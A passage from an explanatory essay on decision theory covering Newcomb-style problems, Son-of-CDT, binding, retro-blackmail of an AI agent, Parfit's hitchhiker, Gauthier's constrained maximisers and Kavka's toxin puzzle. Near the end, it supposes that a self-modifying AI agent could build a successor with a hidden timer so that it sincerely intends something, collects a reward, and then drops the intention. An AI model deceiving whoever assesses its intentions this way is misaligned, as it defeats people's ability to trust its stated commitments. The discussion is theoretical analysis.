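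Joyce's position fits well with Son-of-CDT. If the scan is at 8 a.m., a CDT agent can act on Rachel's wish at 7 a.m. by becoming Irene's type. If the scan was at 6 a.m., the agent is too late to get Irene's options, and its successor two-boxes for the reason Rachel gives.

Her reply also limits what one can infer from an agent's desire to modify itself. Carlsmith imagines a powerful being who pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Adopting the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. He uses the example to show that a good reason to acquire a disposition need not be a reason to think the disposition correct. He allows that the inference might work for modifications whose advantages are robust, or in a restricted class of "fair" cases.

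Arbital tries to define such a class by calling a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will one-box, whatever her reason. The definition excludes a being that hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose, and another that fills the box only for agents who one-box because that option comes first in the alphabet. Both beings respond to how an agent decides, so an agent's losses to them show nothing about the quality of its decisions.

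A causalist can reject this definition. By CDT's standard, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's physical act, and CDT agents do as well as anyone in such problems. Newcomb's problem fails this test because the outcome also depends on the prediction. Under each theory, a problem is fair if its outcome depends only on what that theory lets an agent consider, so an appeal to fairness cannot easily settle the dispute. Arbital also concedes that some problems look fair to a CDT agent but penalise LDT. In one, a being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm were going to pick up a particular $20 bill. The being has no such rule for CDT, and the CDT agent picks up the money.

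The disagreement is about Joyce's claim that Rachel can do nothing now to alter her type. The editors reply that Rachel's algorithm is computing its answer at that moment, and that this answer determines her type. They borrow Gary Drescher's argument that by raising your hand today, you settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. A causalist can accept this and still deny that raising your hand caused the past state.

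### The Binding Principle

A causalist could blame the loss on the agent's inability to commit instead of defending the choice. Meacham (2009) examines the principle behind this response in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He calls it the Binding Principle and attributes it to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this principle, counterintuitive results do not count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

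The case of Satan's Apple motivates the principle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so each time she does better by accepting. She accepts them all and finishes with −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some large but finite number and keep nearly the whole apple. According to the Binding Principle, her loss shows how useful binding is and does not count against standard decision theory.

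Meacham shows that the principle makes it harder for causalists to explain why two-boxers are not rich. It might seem to supply the explanation, since a CDT agent that could commit before the scan would be rich. But causalists often argue that wealth is a poor guide to rationality by pointing to cases in which EDT agents also end up poor, and the principle gives EDT a defence in those cases.

One of them comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who make both of Newcomb's boxes transparent. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The predictor expects this, so each agent gets $1,000. But an EDT agent that can bind itself will commit to one-boxing before it sees the boxes, and will find $1,000,000.

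Arntzenius provides another case. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A CDT agent ignores this and backs the Yankees, for an expected total gain of $7. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox every time, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if it is going to win, and lose $1 than $2 if it is going to lose. It expects to lose $7 over the series. But if it can bind itself before hearing the predictions, it will commit to the Yankees and do as well as the CDT agent.

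The Binding Principle excuses only losses that binding would prevent, so it does not excuse CDT's loss when the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. No commitment the agent could make would affect that prediction. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes and gets $1,000, however well it can bind itself, while an EDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

Meacham himself rejects the principle. Giving an agent the option of binding itself changes the decision problem, and he argues that doing well in the new problem cannot excuse doing badly in the original. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no decision rule could have avoided it without binding. But this does not help standard decision theory, because some decision rules could have avoided the bad result without binding.

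He describes one that tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. In the 2009 draft he calls it committal decision theory, and it later became known as cohesive decision theory. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at the time. The value of a strategy S is

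Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. This supposition can be evidential or causal. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes now. Later evidence still matters, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences, but the agent does not use it to decide which strategy is best.

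A Son-of-CDT agent also evaluates its acts from an earlier standpoint, the moment a CDT agent installed it. Cohesive decision theory needs no installation, foresight or willpower. It instead evaluates acts using the agent's initial credences, which in effect moves the cutoff back to the beginning of the agent's life. Meacham leaves open whether these credences are the agent's actual first beliefs or those it ought to have before it has any evidence.

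This recovers the predictions that a commitment at birth would have affected. The causal version still appears to give no reason to one-box when the prediction came before the agent existed, because following a strategy does not cause such a prediction. The evidential version does give a reason. Meacham acknowledges that his rule also has counterintuitive results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

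### Whether a CDT agent would choose a full LDT successor

A participant in one online discussion disputed the standard description of Son-of-CDT. He imagined a CDT agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent can keep control, hand it to a successor with the 7 a.m. cutoff, or hand it to a full LDT successor. He argued that the LDT successor would one-box in Newcomb's problem even if the scan took place before the handover. The predictor would foresee this, so the successor would gain more resources and make more paperclips. The CDT agent should therefore choose the LDT successor, because only that choice would cause this result.

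Another participant replied that this is true only if "causes" has an unusual meaning. A CDT agent evaluates the handover as though earlier predictions were uncorrelated with it. An agent that is free to rewrite itself can also be seen as a series of agents, each choosing the next. So if a CDT agent would build a full LDT successor, it would also rewrite itself as a full LDT agent. But the first participant had already agreed that a CDT agent would never commit itself to acting on correlations formed in the past.

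He then conceded that he had assumed the handover would make the predictor revise its prediction and put the money in the box. This is a feature of one particular problem, and it would make the prediction an effect of the handover. A successor with the cutoff would then one-box too.

If the predictor used a 6 a.m. scan and doesn't revise its prediction, a CDT agent expects the successor with the cutoff to earn $1,000 more than the LDT successor. If the predictor used data from after the handover, both successors one-box and earn the same amount. By the CDT agent's calculation, then, the LDT successor never earns more in Newcomb's problem and sometimes earns less. The agent could still have another causal reason to prefer the LDT successor, such as simpler code that takes less work to write.

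A commenter on *Can you control the past* reaches a conclusion similar to the first participant's by a different argument. He imagines Alice and Bob, who never doubt CDT. They agree that someone surprised by Newcomb's problem should two-box, but that it would be better to have committed to one-boxing. So they decide to commit now, for the whole class of problems that Newcomb's belongs to. Once they have worked out the mathematics, they have something very much like LDT. Another commenter replies that they would still two-box if the prediction came before their conversation, even if the predictor had foreseen how the conversation would end.

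### A blackmailer with the original source code

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show how costly the cutoff can be. In the ordinary version, a wealthy AI agent trades on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict perfectly how it will act. The researcher also has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will deploy the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

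Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. If the agent can commit before the researcher obtains its code, it has a good causal reason to install a policy of refusing to pay. The researcher will then find that policy in the code and won't blackmail the agent.

In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. If the agent would install a policy of refusing blackmail, the researcher would work this out from the original code and not deploy the virus. But a CDT agent will not install the policy, because nothing it does now can change what the original code implies.

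Let b be the agent's credence that the researcher will deploy the virus, which the agent treats as the same whichever policy it installs. A policy of paying then has an expected cost of b × $100 million and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of b × $150 million, so refusing looks worse by b × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that blackmail is coming would pay $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. The agent therefore keeps the policy of paying, the researcher foresees this, and the blackmail goes ahead.

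Committing earlier in the agent's life would not help. Even if the agent can modify itself before the researcher obtains its original code, it reasons that the researcher will consult an instance that starts from that code. If that instance would commit to refusing, the agent is safe whatever it installs. If it would not, the agent will face blackmail and is better off free to pay. Installing refusal does not seem to help in either case. As with a twin started from an old backup, the problem is that the code predates the commitment, even if the researcher obtains it afterward.

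A programmer who writes refusal into the agent's original code affects everything that anyone later infers from that code, so she has an ordinary causal reason to do so. But the agent cannot protect itself this way. Soares and Fallenstein warn that anyone with the original code can put the agent into a problem that began in its causal past. In Newcomb's problem, an early scan means the agent misses a prize it might have won, whereas here it gives other people a reason to attack the agent.

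A causalist can extend Rachel's reply to this case. The researcher targets agents of the paying type. Such an agent must lose either $100 million or $150 million, and it correctly chooses the smaller loss. It can wish it had started as the refusing type and still deny that refusing now would be rational. Gibbard and Harper make the general point that if someone who predicts behaviour well rewards irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

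Meacham finds this kind of answer unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Someone who starts from a different theory of rational choice will deny that the rewarded act was irrational. The reply also fits retro-blackmail less well than it fits Joyce's dialogue. Rachel can do nothing about her type, but this agent can become the refusing type and would pay not to. The causalist has to say that the change would come too late, because the researcher responds to the type implied by the original code. That is correct about what the change would cause, but it leaves the agent exposed to anyone with the old code, even though the agent can foresee the danger and has full power to rewrite itself.

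### Giving credence to being a simulation

The cutoff depends on the agent's belief that it is acting after the predictor obtained its data. Cooper and colleagues study a rival repair that casts doubt on this belief, because the agent might be the predictor's simulation and so could have a causal reason to one-box.

Let c be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real player's money in either case. As the simulation, she adds $1,000,000 by one-boxing. As the real player, she loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by CDT's own standard when

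c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

that is, when c is greater than 1 in 1,001. At even odds, one-boxing is better by $499,500. She needs no commitment, since the causal reason is available when she chooses.

The idea could also remove the cutoff. An agent choosing a successor at 7 a.m. might be a simulation that the predictor is running from its 6 a.m. scan. If the agent assigns this a probability above 1 in 1,001, it has a causal reason to install one-boxing. A similar calculation applies to retro-blackmail if the agent expects to pay when blackmailed. If it is the researcher's simulation, refusing saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent and the virus is already in place, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Refusing is therefore better if the agent's credence that it is the simulation exceeds one third.

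These results depend on the predictor's method. A great-grandfather judging a child's character, or a predictor reading DNA, may not be running any process that the player could turn out to be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway. On one view, whether she should depends only on how the prediction behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction matches her behaviour exactly. Carlsmith does not think that uncertainty about who or where one is can save CDT.

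If the predictor is imperfect, the player also has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time as one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a simulation and acts on the result. If the player gives heads and tails equal credence, and divides her credence in tails equally between being simulated and being real, her credence that she is the simulation is one quarter. This is the "halfing" approach from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot tell which awakening it is. The "thirding" approach counts the expected number of players in each position and gives one third. One-boxing has a higher expected payoff by $249,250 if the credence is one quarter and by about $332,667 if it is one third.

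To see how far this generalises, they describe other agents and predictors with a dependence function, which maps the probabilities in the player's policy to the probabilities in theirs. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility in advance. They calculate this as EDT does, by conditioning on the policy, so a prediction made before the player's birth counts too.

| Dependence function | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
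|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | A finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly, and the best policy is compatible with CDT in that model |
| Continuous | Simulation models can approximate it ever more closely, with CDT-compatible policies that approach the best ones |
| Differentiable | Suitable beliefs exist for the original problem, and the best policy is compatible with CDT |
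| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy compatible with CDT |

In the last row, "reasonable" means that the player gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, thinks that acting in a certain way makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. Cooper and colleagues show that the positive results also require the other agents to randomise independently each time they act.

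Nozick's original predictor responds discontinuously to the player's probability of one-boxing. It leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to decide by a random process, such as a coin toss. A player certain to one-box finds the box full, but one who deliberately leaves even a tiny chance of two-boxing finds it empty. The positive results do not cover such a predictor.

Even where they apply, these results show only that the best policy is compatible with CDT, meaning that a player who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate. Other policies can be compatible too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and forgets the first occasion. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The more likely Dorothea is to cooperate, the more likely Theodora is to cooperate on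 each occasion. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

With those beliefs, three policies are compatible with CDT: always defecting (expected utility about 2.08), cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 (about 2.19), and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 (about 1.68). The 0.88 policy is the best available to her, and the 0.36 policy is the worst. A CDT player who expected to follow the worst policy would still see no causal reason to change it.

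## A promise to be kept after the benefit has arrived

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent knows when she acts that she already has the benefit, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem chooses without knowing whether the closed box is full. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver has no way to make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

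The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where less is at stake. A motorist's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver there, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home. He is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that once he is home he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can see this too, so the motorist spends the night in the desert.

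Parfit argues that the motorist cannot simply decide to pay, even though deciding would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide, he must believe that he will no longer be never self-denying when the time comes. He could sincerely believe this and be wrong, in which case he would pass a lie detector test and still keep the money. Parfit rules this out by stipulating that the motorist would have the belief only if it were true. The driver's accuracy is therefore best understood as the chance of being right about whether the passenger will pay.

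### How accurate the driver must be

Let a be that chance, and count being left in the desert as $0. A payer gets a lift with probability a and is then $999,000 better off after paying. A refuser gets a lift only if the driver misjudges her, which has probability 1 − a, and then keeps the full $1,000,000. Being a payer is better when

a × $999,000 > (1 − a) × $1,000,000

that is, when a exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003. At 99 per cent accuracy, a payer expects $989,010 and a refuser expects $10,000. The threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05 per cent in the twin dilemma because a payer parts with her $1,000 only if she has been rescued.

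If the lift is worth B and the price is c, a motorist who will pay does better than one who won't only if the driver's chance of correctly predicting which kind of motorist she has met is greater than B/(2B − c). For a motorist who would give $1,500 to avoid a night in the desert and has promised $1,000, that threshold is 75 per cent.

### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse in town

Once a CDT agent has reached the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and could not affect the journey, so she would refuse. The driver foresees this and almost always leaves her behind.

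An EDT agent also refuses to pay, although she would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where her choice is evidence about what is in a box she cannot see into. In this case she already knows that she is safe, so the probability that the driver rescued her is 1 whether she pays or not, and she would learn nothing from paying except that she had lost $1,000. According to Arbital, if she noticed herself refusing, she would conclude that the driver must have misread her face.

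Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where both theories also recommend taking the extra money. Yet many people who would take both transparent boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this difference comes from how the stories are told. Newcomb's player can see the money she would be leaving, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert and the betrayal of a rescuer. If they are right, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is weak evidence for any decision theory, because it is partly moral.

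An EDT agent would do better here if she knew less. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. The hitchhiker's equivalent would be to fill in a form, before she could tell whether she had reached the city, authorising a payment to the driver if she was rescued. Ticking "yes" would be good news about her chances of rescue. It would have an expected value of $989,010, against $10,000 for "no", but once she could see the city she would prefer "no".

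An LDT agent pays. In Arbital's analysis, the driver's prediction and the agent's act in town both depend on what her algorithm outputs for the situation of being in town. She supposes that this output is "refuse", works out the consequences, and concludes that she would have died in the desert, even though she is standing safely in the city. Causalists find this step the hardest to accept. Every decision theory has agents imagine acts they will not perform, but here the imagined act also implies a past that contradicts what the agent can see.

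### Binding oneself in the desert

If a CDT agent can install a policy while she is still in the desert, that policy affects the driver's judgement, which comes later. Installing "pay on arrival" raises her chance of a lift from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so by ordinary causal reasoning it is worth $979,010 more to her than a policy of refusing. As a Son-of-CDT agent, she then pays in town because she still evaluates her acts from the standpoint she had in the desert, when she could affect whether she got a lift.

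The order of events matters here, as it did with the brain scans. Suppose the driver will decide whether to stop by consulting notes of an interview held with the agent the day before. Nothing the agent installs in the desert can change those notes, so her successor would refuse to keep the promise. An agent who gains the power to commit only when she reaches the city also has no causal reason to use it.

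By the time the successor pays, its designer has already received the whole benefit. The agent loses money by paying, and the driver no longer has any leverage over her, so by CDT's standard the payment is a mistake, even though it was wise to arrange it. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected that description in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too.

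### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier's subject is keeping agreements. He accepts that rational people pursue their own advantage, and concedes that keeping an agreement can be worse for the person who keeps it, and that she may know this. His argument, which Joseph Mintoff (1993) sets out step by step in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, compares two types of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what has the highest expected value for her, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with others who will cooperate.

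The constrained maximiser compares what she expects from cooperating with what she would get if both players defected. Let z be her credence that the other player will cooperate. With the dollar payoffs from the twin dilemma, cooperating is worth z × $1,000,000 to her and mutual defection is worth $1,000, so she cooperates when z exceeds 0.001 and defects when it is lower. Her comparison leaves out the extra $1,000 she would always get by defecting herself.

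Gauthier then considers which type it is better to be, assuming at first that everyone can see everyone else's type. Write c for the value of mutual cooperation and d for the value of mutual defection, and let p be the probability that the other person is a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser gets d, because nobody cooperates with her. A constrained maximiser expects

p × c + (1 − p) × d

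which is more than d whenever p is above zero. With the dollar payoffs, if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, being another is worth $100,900 and being a straightforward maximiser is worth $1,000.

Mintoff finds a gap in this calculation. When two constrained maximisers meet, each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but nothing guarantees that either will form that expectation, and each could wait indefinitely for the other. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, who proposes that each look for some other property in her partner, such as a readiness to cooperate when moving second, after seeing the other cooperate. Parfit's hitchhiker needs this property, since the driver has already done her part by the time the hitchhiker must do his.

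Another of Mintoff's objections concerns p. Gauthier treats a choice between cooperating and defecting as strategic, meaning that each person's choice responds to what she expects of the others, but he treats the choice of a disposition as though others' dispositions were fixed. Gauthier describes the choice of a disposition as only a heuristic device for showing which disposition it is best to have. Mintoff thinks the inconsistency returns when one considers having a disposition, since the others' dispositions again appear as fixed. If the choice is only a device, however, Gauthier's argument, unlike the case for Son-of-CDT, doesn't require that anyone installed anything at a particular time.

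### How well cooperators must recognise each other

People can't read each other's dispositions perfectly, so Gauthier replaces the assumption of transparency with one of translucency, under which others can judge a person's disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. Two constrained maximisers may then fail to recognise each other and miss the benefits of cooperating, or a straightforward maximiser may pass for a constrained one and exploit someone who cooperates.

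A condition for constrained maximisation to pay can be reconstructed from these possibilities. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p (no longer the share of cooperators, as it was above). A straightforward maximiser deceives and exploits a constrained one with probability q. In all other encounters, both defect and get d. Write t for the value of exploiting someone and s for the value of being exploited. A constrained maximiser gains c − d from each successful recognition and loses d − s each time someone exploits her, while a straightforward maximiser gains t − d from each successful deception. Being a constrained maximiser is better when

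r × p × (c − d) − (1 − r) × q × (d − s) > r × q × (t − d)

or, after rearranging, when

p/q > (t − d)/(c − d) + ((1 − r)/r) × (d − s)/(c − d)

With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (t = 3, c = 2, d = 1, s = 0), the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other at least three times as often as they fall for an impostor. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of four.

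| | Meeting a constrained maximiser | Meeting a straightforward maximiser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

Constrained maximisation is better by 0.1. If impostors succeed 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, straightforward maximisation is better, averaging 1.3 against 1.25. Cooperators also do worse when they are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, the required ratio rises to 11.

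With the dollar payoffs and an evenly split population, a ratio of about 1.002 is enough, because the gains from cooperation are so large compared with everything else. As r approaches 1, the required ratio falls to about 1.001. If one separates the driver's two kinds of error, the same condition holds in the hitchhiker case, where the driver must trust payers about 1.001 times as often as refusers. A payer never risks being exploited, since she pays only after the driver has delivered her.

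These results concern which type of agent does better. Critics of Gauthier can accept all of them and still deny that a constrained maximiser acts rationally when she chooses not to defect.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit takes this view. He works with the Self-interest Theory, under which it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. The theory applies to changing one's motives as well as to ordinary acts. If becoming trustworthy would make a person's life go better, it is irrational for him not to become so when he can, although he will then sometimes keep promises even though keeping them is worse for him. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

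He gives the example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed, and she believes that doing so is against her own interests. But she would stop only if she cared less about the books, and then her work would bore her. She can regard the periods of overwork as irrational and still think them worth accepting in order to keep caring as much as she does.

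Parfit's best-known case is more extreme. A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open his safe, threatening to shoot the owner's children one by one. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family so that they cannot identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The owner remembers reading Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber gains nothing by staying. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is too confused to note down the car's number plate.

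On any plausible theory, it is rational to take the drug and to stay under its influence until the robber leaves. Parfit concludes that an act may be irrational even if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

Gauthier replied that the owner's crazy behaviour is rational on any view, because it usefully convinces the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit (2001) responded in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by changing the example so that the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does. The owner's behaviour afterwards then has no further effect on the robber. The owner beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts still come from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view they are rational.

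The revised case is a strong objection to the general principle that any act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having, but it has less force against paying the driver. Burning the manuscripts plays no part in deterring the robber, who would still have left if the drug had only made the owner unable to open the safe. But the driver is trying to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay could therefore give up Gauthier's general principle and keep a narrower one, which covers only acts whose prediction brought the benefit.

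### The threat on the island

Parfit has another case that does test the narrower principle. Two people share a desert island. Both are transparent, and both begin as never self-denying. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since a threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten him. He does so, and also makes himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Then the threat-fulfiller momentarily forgets that his former slave has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless he is given a coconut. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and the threat-fulfiller blows up the island, killing them both.

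It was rational for him to become a threat-ignorer and to acquire the belief that went with it. But Parfit thinks the refusal itself was plainly irrational, since it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. The threatener was supposed to foresee that he would refuse, so we can't dismiss the refusal as a side effect, as we can the burnt manuscripts.

In the later essay, Parfit considers three possible versions of Gauthier's position. On principle A, it is rational to act on a disposition if, when acquiring it, one had good reason to expect it to make one's life go better. Gauthier at first accepted this, along with its implication that the former slave should refuse and die. He later moved to principle B, which requires that one *still* has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better, and the fatal threat removes that reason.

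Parfit then adds that the former slave would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. His disposition has now done him more good than harm, so under B he should still refuse to give up the coconut, even though he would soon be free if he gave it up. To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier would need principle C, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it *now* makes one's life go better. The table applies the three principles to the hitchhiker as well.

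| Principle | Hitchhiker in town | Fatal threat | Fatal threat after the disposition has saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good reason to acquire it at the time | Pay | Refuse and die | Refuse and die |
| B: acquiring it still seems to have been beneficial | Pay | No support for refusing | Refuse and die |
| C: having it now is beneficial | No support for paying | No support for refusing | No support for refusing |

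The version that avoids both deaths also removes the reason to pay the driver. Being trustworthy helped the hitchhiker while he was negotiating for a lift. In town it only costs him money, unless he is already seeking another favour from someone who can tell whether he is trustworthy. Parfit argues similarly about agreements in general that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness is in our interests while we are negotiating, and that it would be better to lose it for just long enough to break a promise quickly and in secret.

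Gauthier says that any exception to the former slave's disposition to ignore threats could have made it less valuable in advance, since a threatener who knew about the exception could exploit it. This counts against the objection that the disposition was too crude and should have included an exception for disasters. Parfit adds that anyone who allows exceptions to ignoring threats must also allow them to trustworthiness, and the argument for keeping costly promises would then fail.

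Someone who evaluates whole policies in advance, as Meacham's rule requires, can accept the refusal as the rare bad outcome of a good policy. Suppose the man values life as a slave at 10, a free life at 100 and death at 0, and the probability of a lapse followed by a fatal threat is 1 per cent. Always ignoring threats is then worth 99 in advance, and giving in is worth 10. A defender of the policy will say that the former slave had a 99 per cent chance of freedom only because he would refuse even in the other 1 per cent of cases. Parfit replies that the man now knows he is in that 1 per cent, and that his past expectations give him no reason to die.

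### Whether the correct theory should recommend itself

In an older form of his argument, Gauthier began with the Self-interest Theory, argued that people would do better if they believed his revised theory, and concluded that the revised theory was true. Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the revised theory must be false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, the fact that it recommends believing the revised theory doesn't show that the revised theory is true.

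Gauthier later argued for his theory without starting from the Self-interest Theory. Parfit replies that the benefits of a belief are still no evidence that it is true. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and concedes that they could be false. Parfit's version of the demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

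Yudkowsky and Soares, who count Gauthier among earlier writers with similar ideas, disagree with Parfit because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to stop using CDT at the first opportunity. They give CDT credit for revealing its own flaws, but think this makes it a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice. They also point out that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from the people one loves.

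Parfit had already considered theories that recommend believing something other than themselves. He calls them self-effacing and denies that self-effacement is a defect. He sees no reason to assume that the best theory recommends belief in itself, though it would be natural to hope so. The Self-interest Theory gives each person the aim that his life go as well as possible. Someone who gives up the theory because it recommends doing so has followed it successfully, and his life goes better as a result.

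For Parfit, the driver in the hitchhiker case rewards a disposition, and the later payment is the cost of having it. A defender of FDT could reply that the driver responds to what the hitchhiker will do in town, whatever she believes about rationality. On this account, she gets the lift because her decision procedure outputs "pay", whereas only a contrived demon would reward a belief about pink bow ties. If this reply is right, Parfit's argument about belief doesn't refute FDT, although his coconut case still challenges the policy an FDT agent would adopt.

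### Kavka's toxin puzzle

All these arguments assume that the agent can acquire the disposition somehow. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) casts doubt on whether she can do so merely by making up her mind. A billionaire offers a person $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

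She would gladly accept a day's illness for $1,000,000. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. Kavka argues that a rational person would foresee that she would not drink, and so could not intend to. The puzzle arises when she has only her own resolve to rely on. With a binding device she would have no difficulty, because she could hire someone to force the toxin down her throat, or bet a large sum that she will drink it, and then expect to drink for an ordinary reason.

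Gauthier argues that she can form the intention, because drinking would be rational. In his view, she should consider only the acts compatible with her commitment and choose the one that belongs to the best life available to her. If she sincerely committed herself at midnight, not drinking is no longer a compatible act. She ends up ill and $1,000,000 richer, and she never has the option of being rich and well. On Kavka's view, she stays well but gets no money.

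The billionaire pays for an intention to drink the toxin, whereas the driver gives a ride based on an accurate prediction of whether the passenger will pay. A CDT agent that could write its own successor could exploit this difference. Against the billionaire, its best successor would sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, but would lose the intention by noon, perhaps because of a timer in its code. The successor could not know about the timer, because it would then expect not to drink. Parfit similarly notes that a hypnotist hired to give someone a useful belief must also make them forget why they have it. The timer would not work on an accurate driver, who would foresee its effect.

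Gauthier applies the same reasoning about intention to nuclear deterrence. A country might prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even if retaliating after an attack would be pointless and suicidal. He claims that leaders who thought retaliation was irrational could not form the intention, and that if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out. David Lewis agrees that forming the intention could be rational but denies that retaliating would be.

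Parfit sides with Lewis. He thinks the intention to retaliate protects the country, and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of having it. Someone can think it best to arrange things so that retaliation would follow, yet still think retaliating irrational. Parfit allows that people with this view may need an indirect method of acquiring the intention, such as drugs or hypnosis, while people who think retaliation rational might form it simply by deciding to. But he doubts that this gives Gauthier's side much advantage. They would first have to persuade themselves that a suicidal act is rational, and it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it would be useful.

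### Resolute choice

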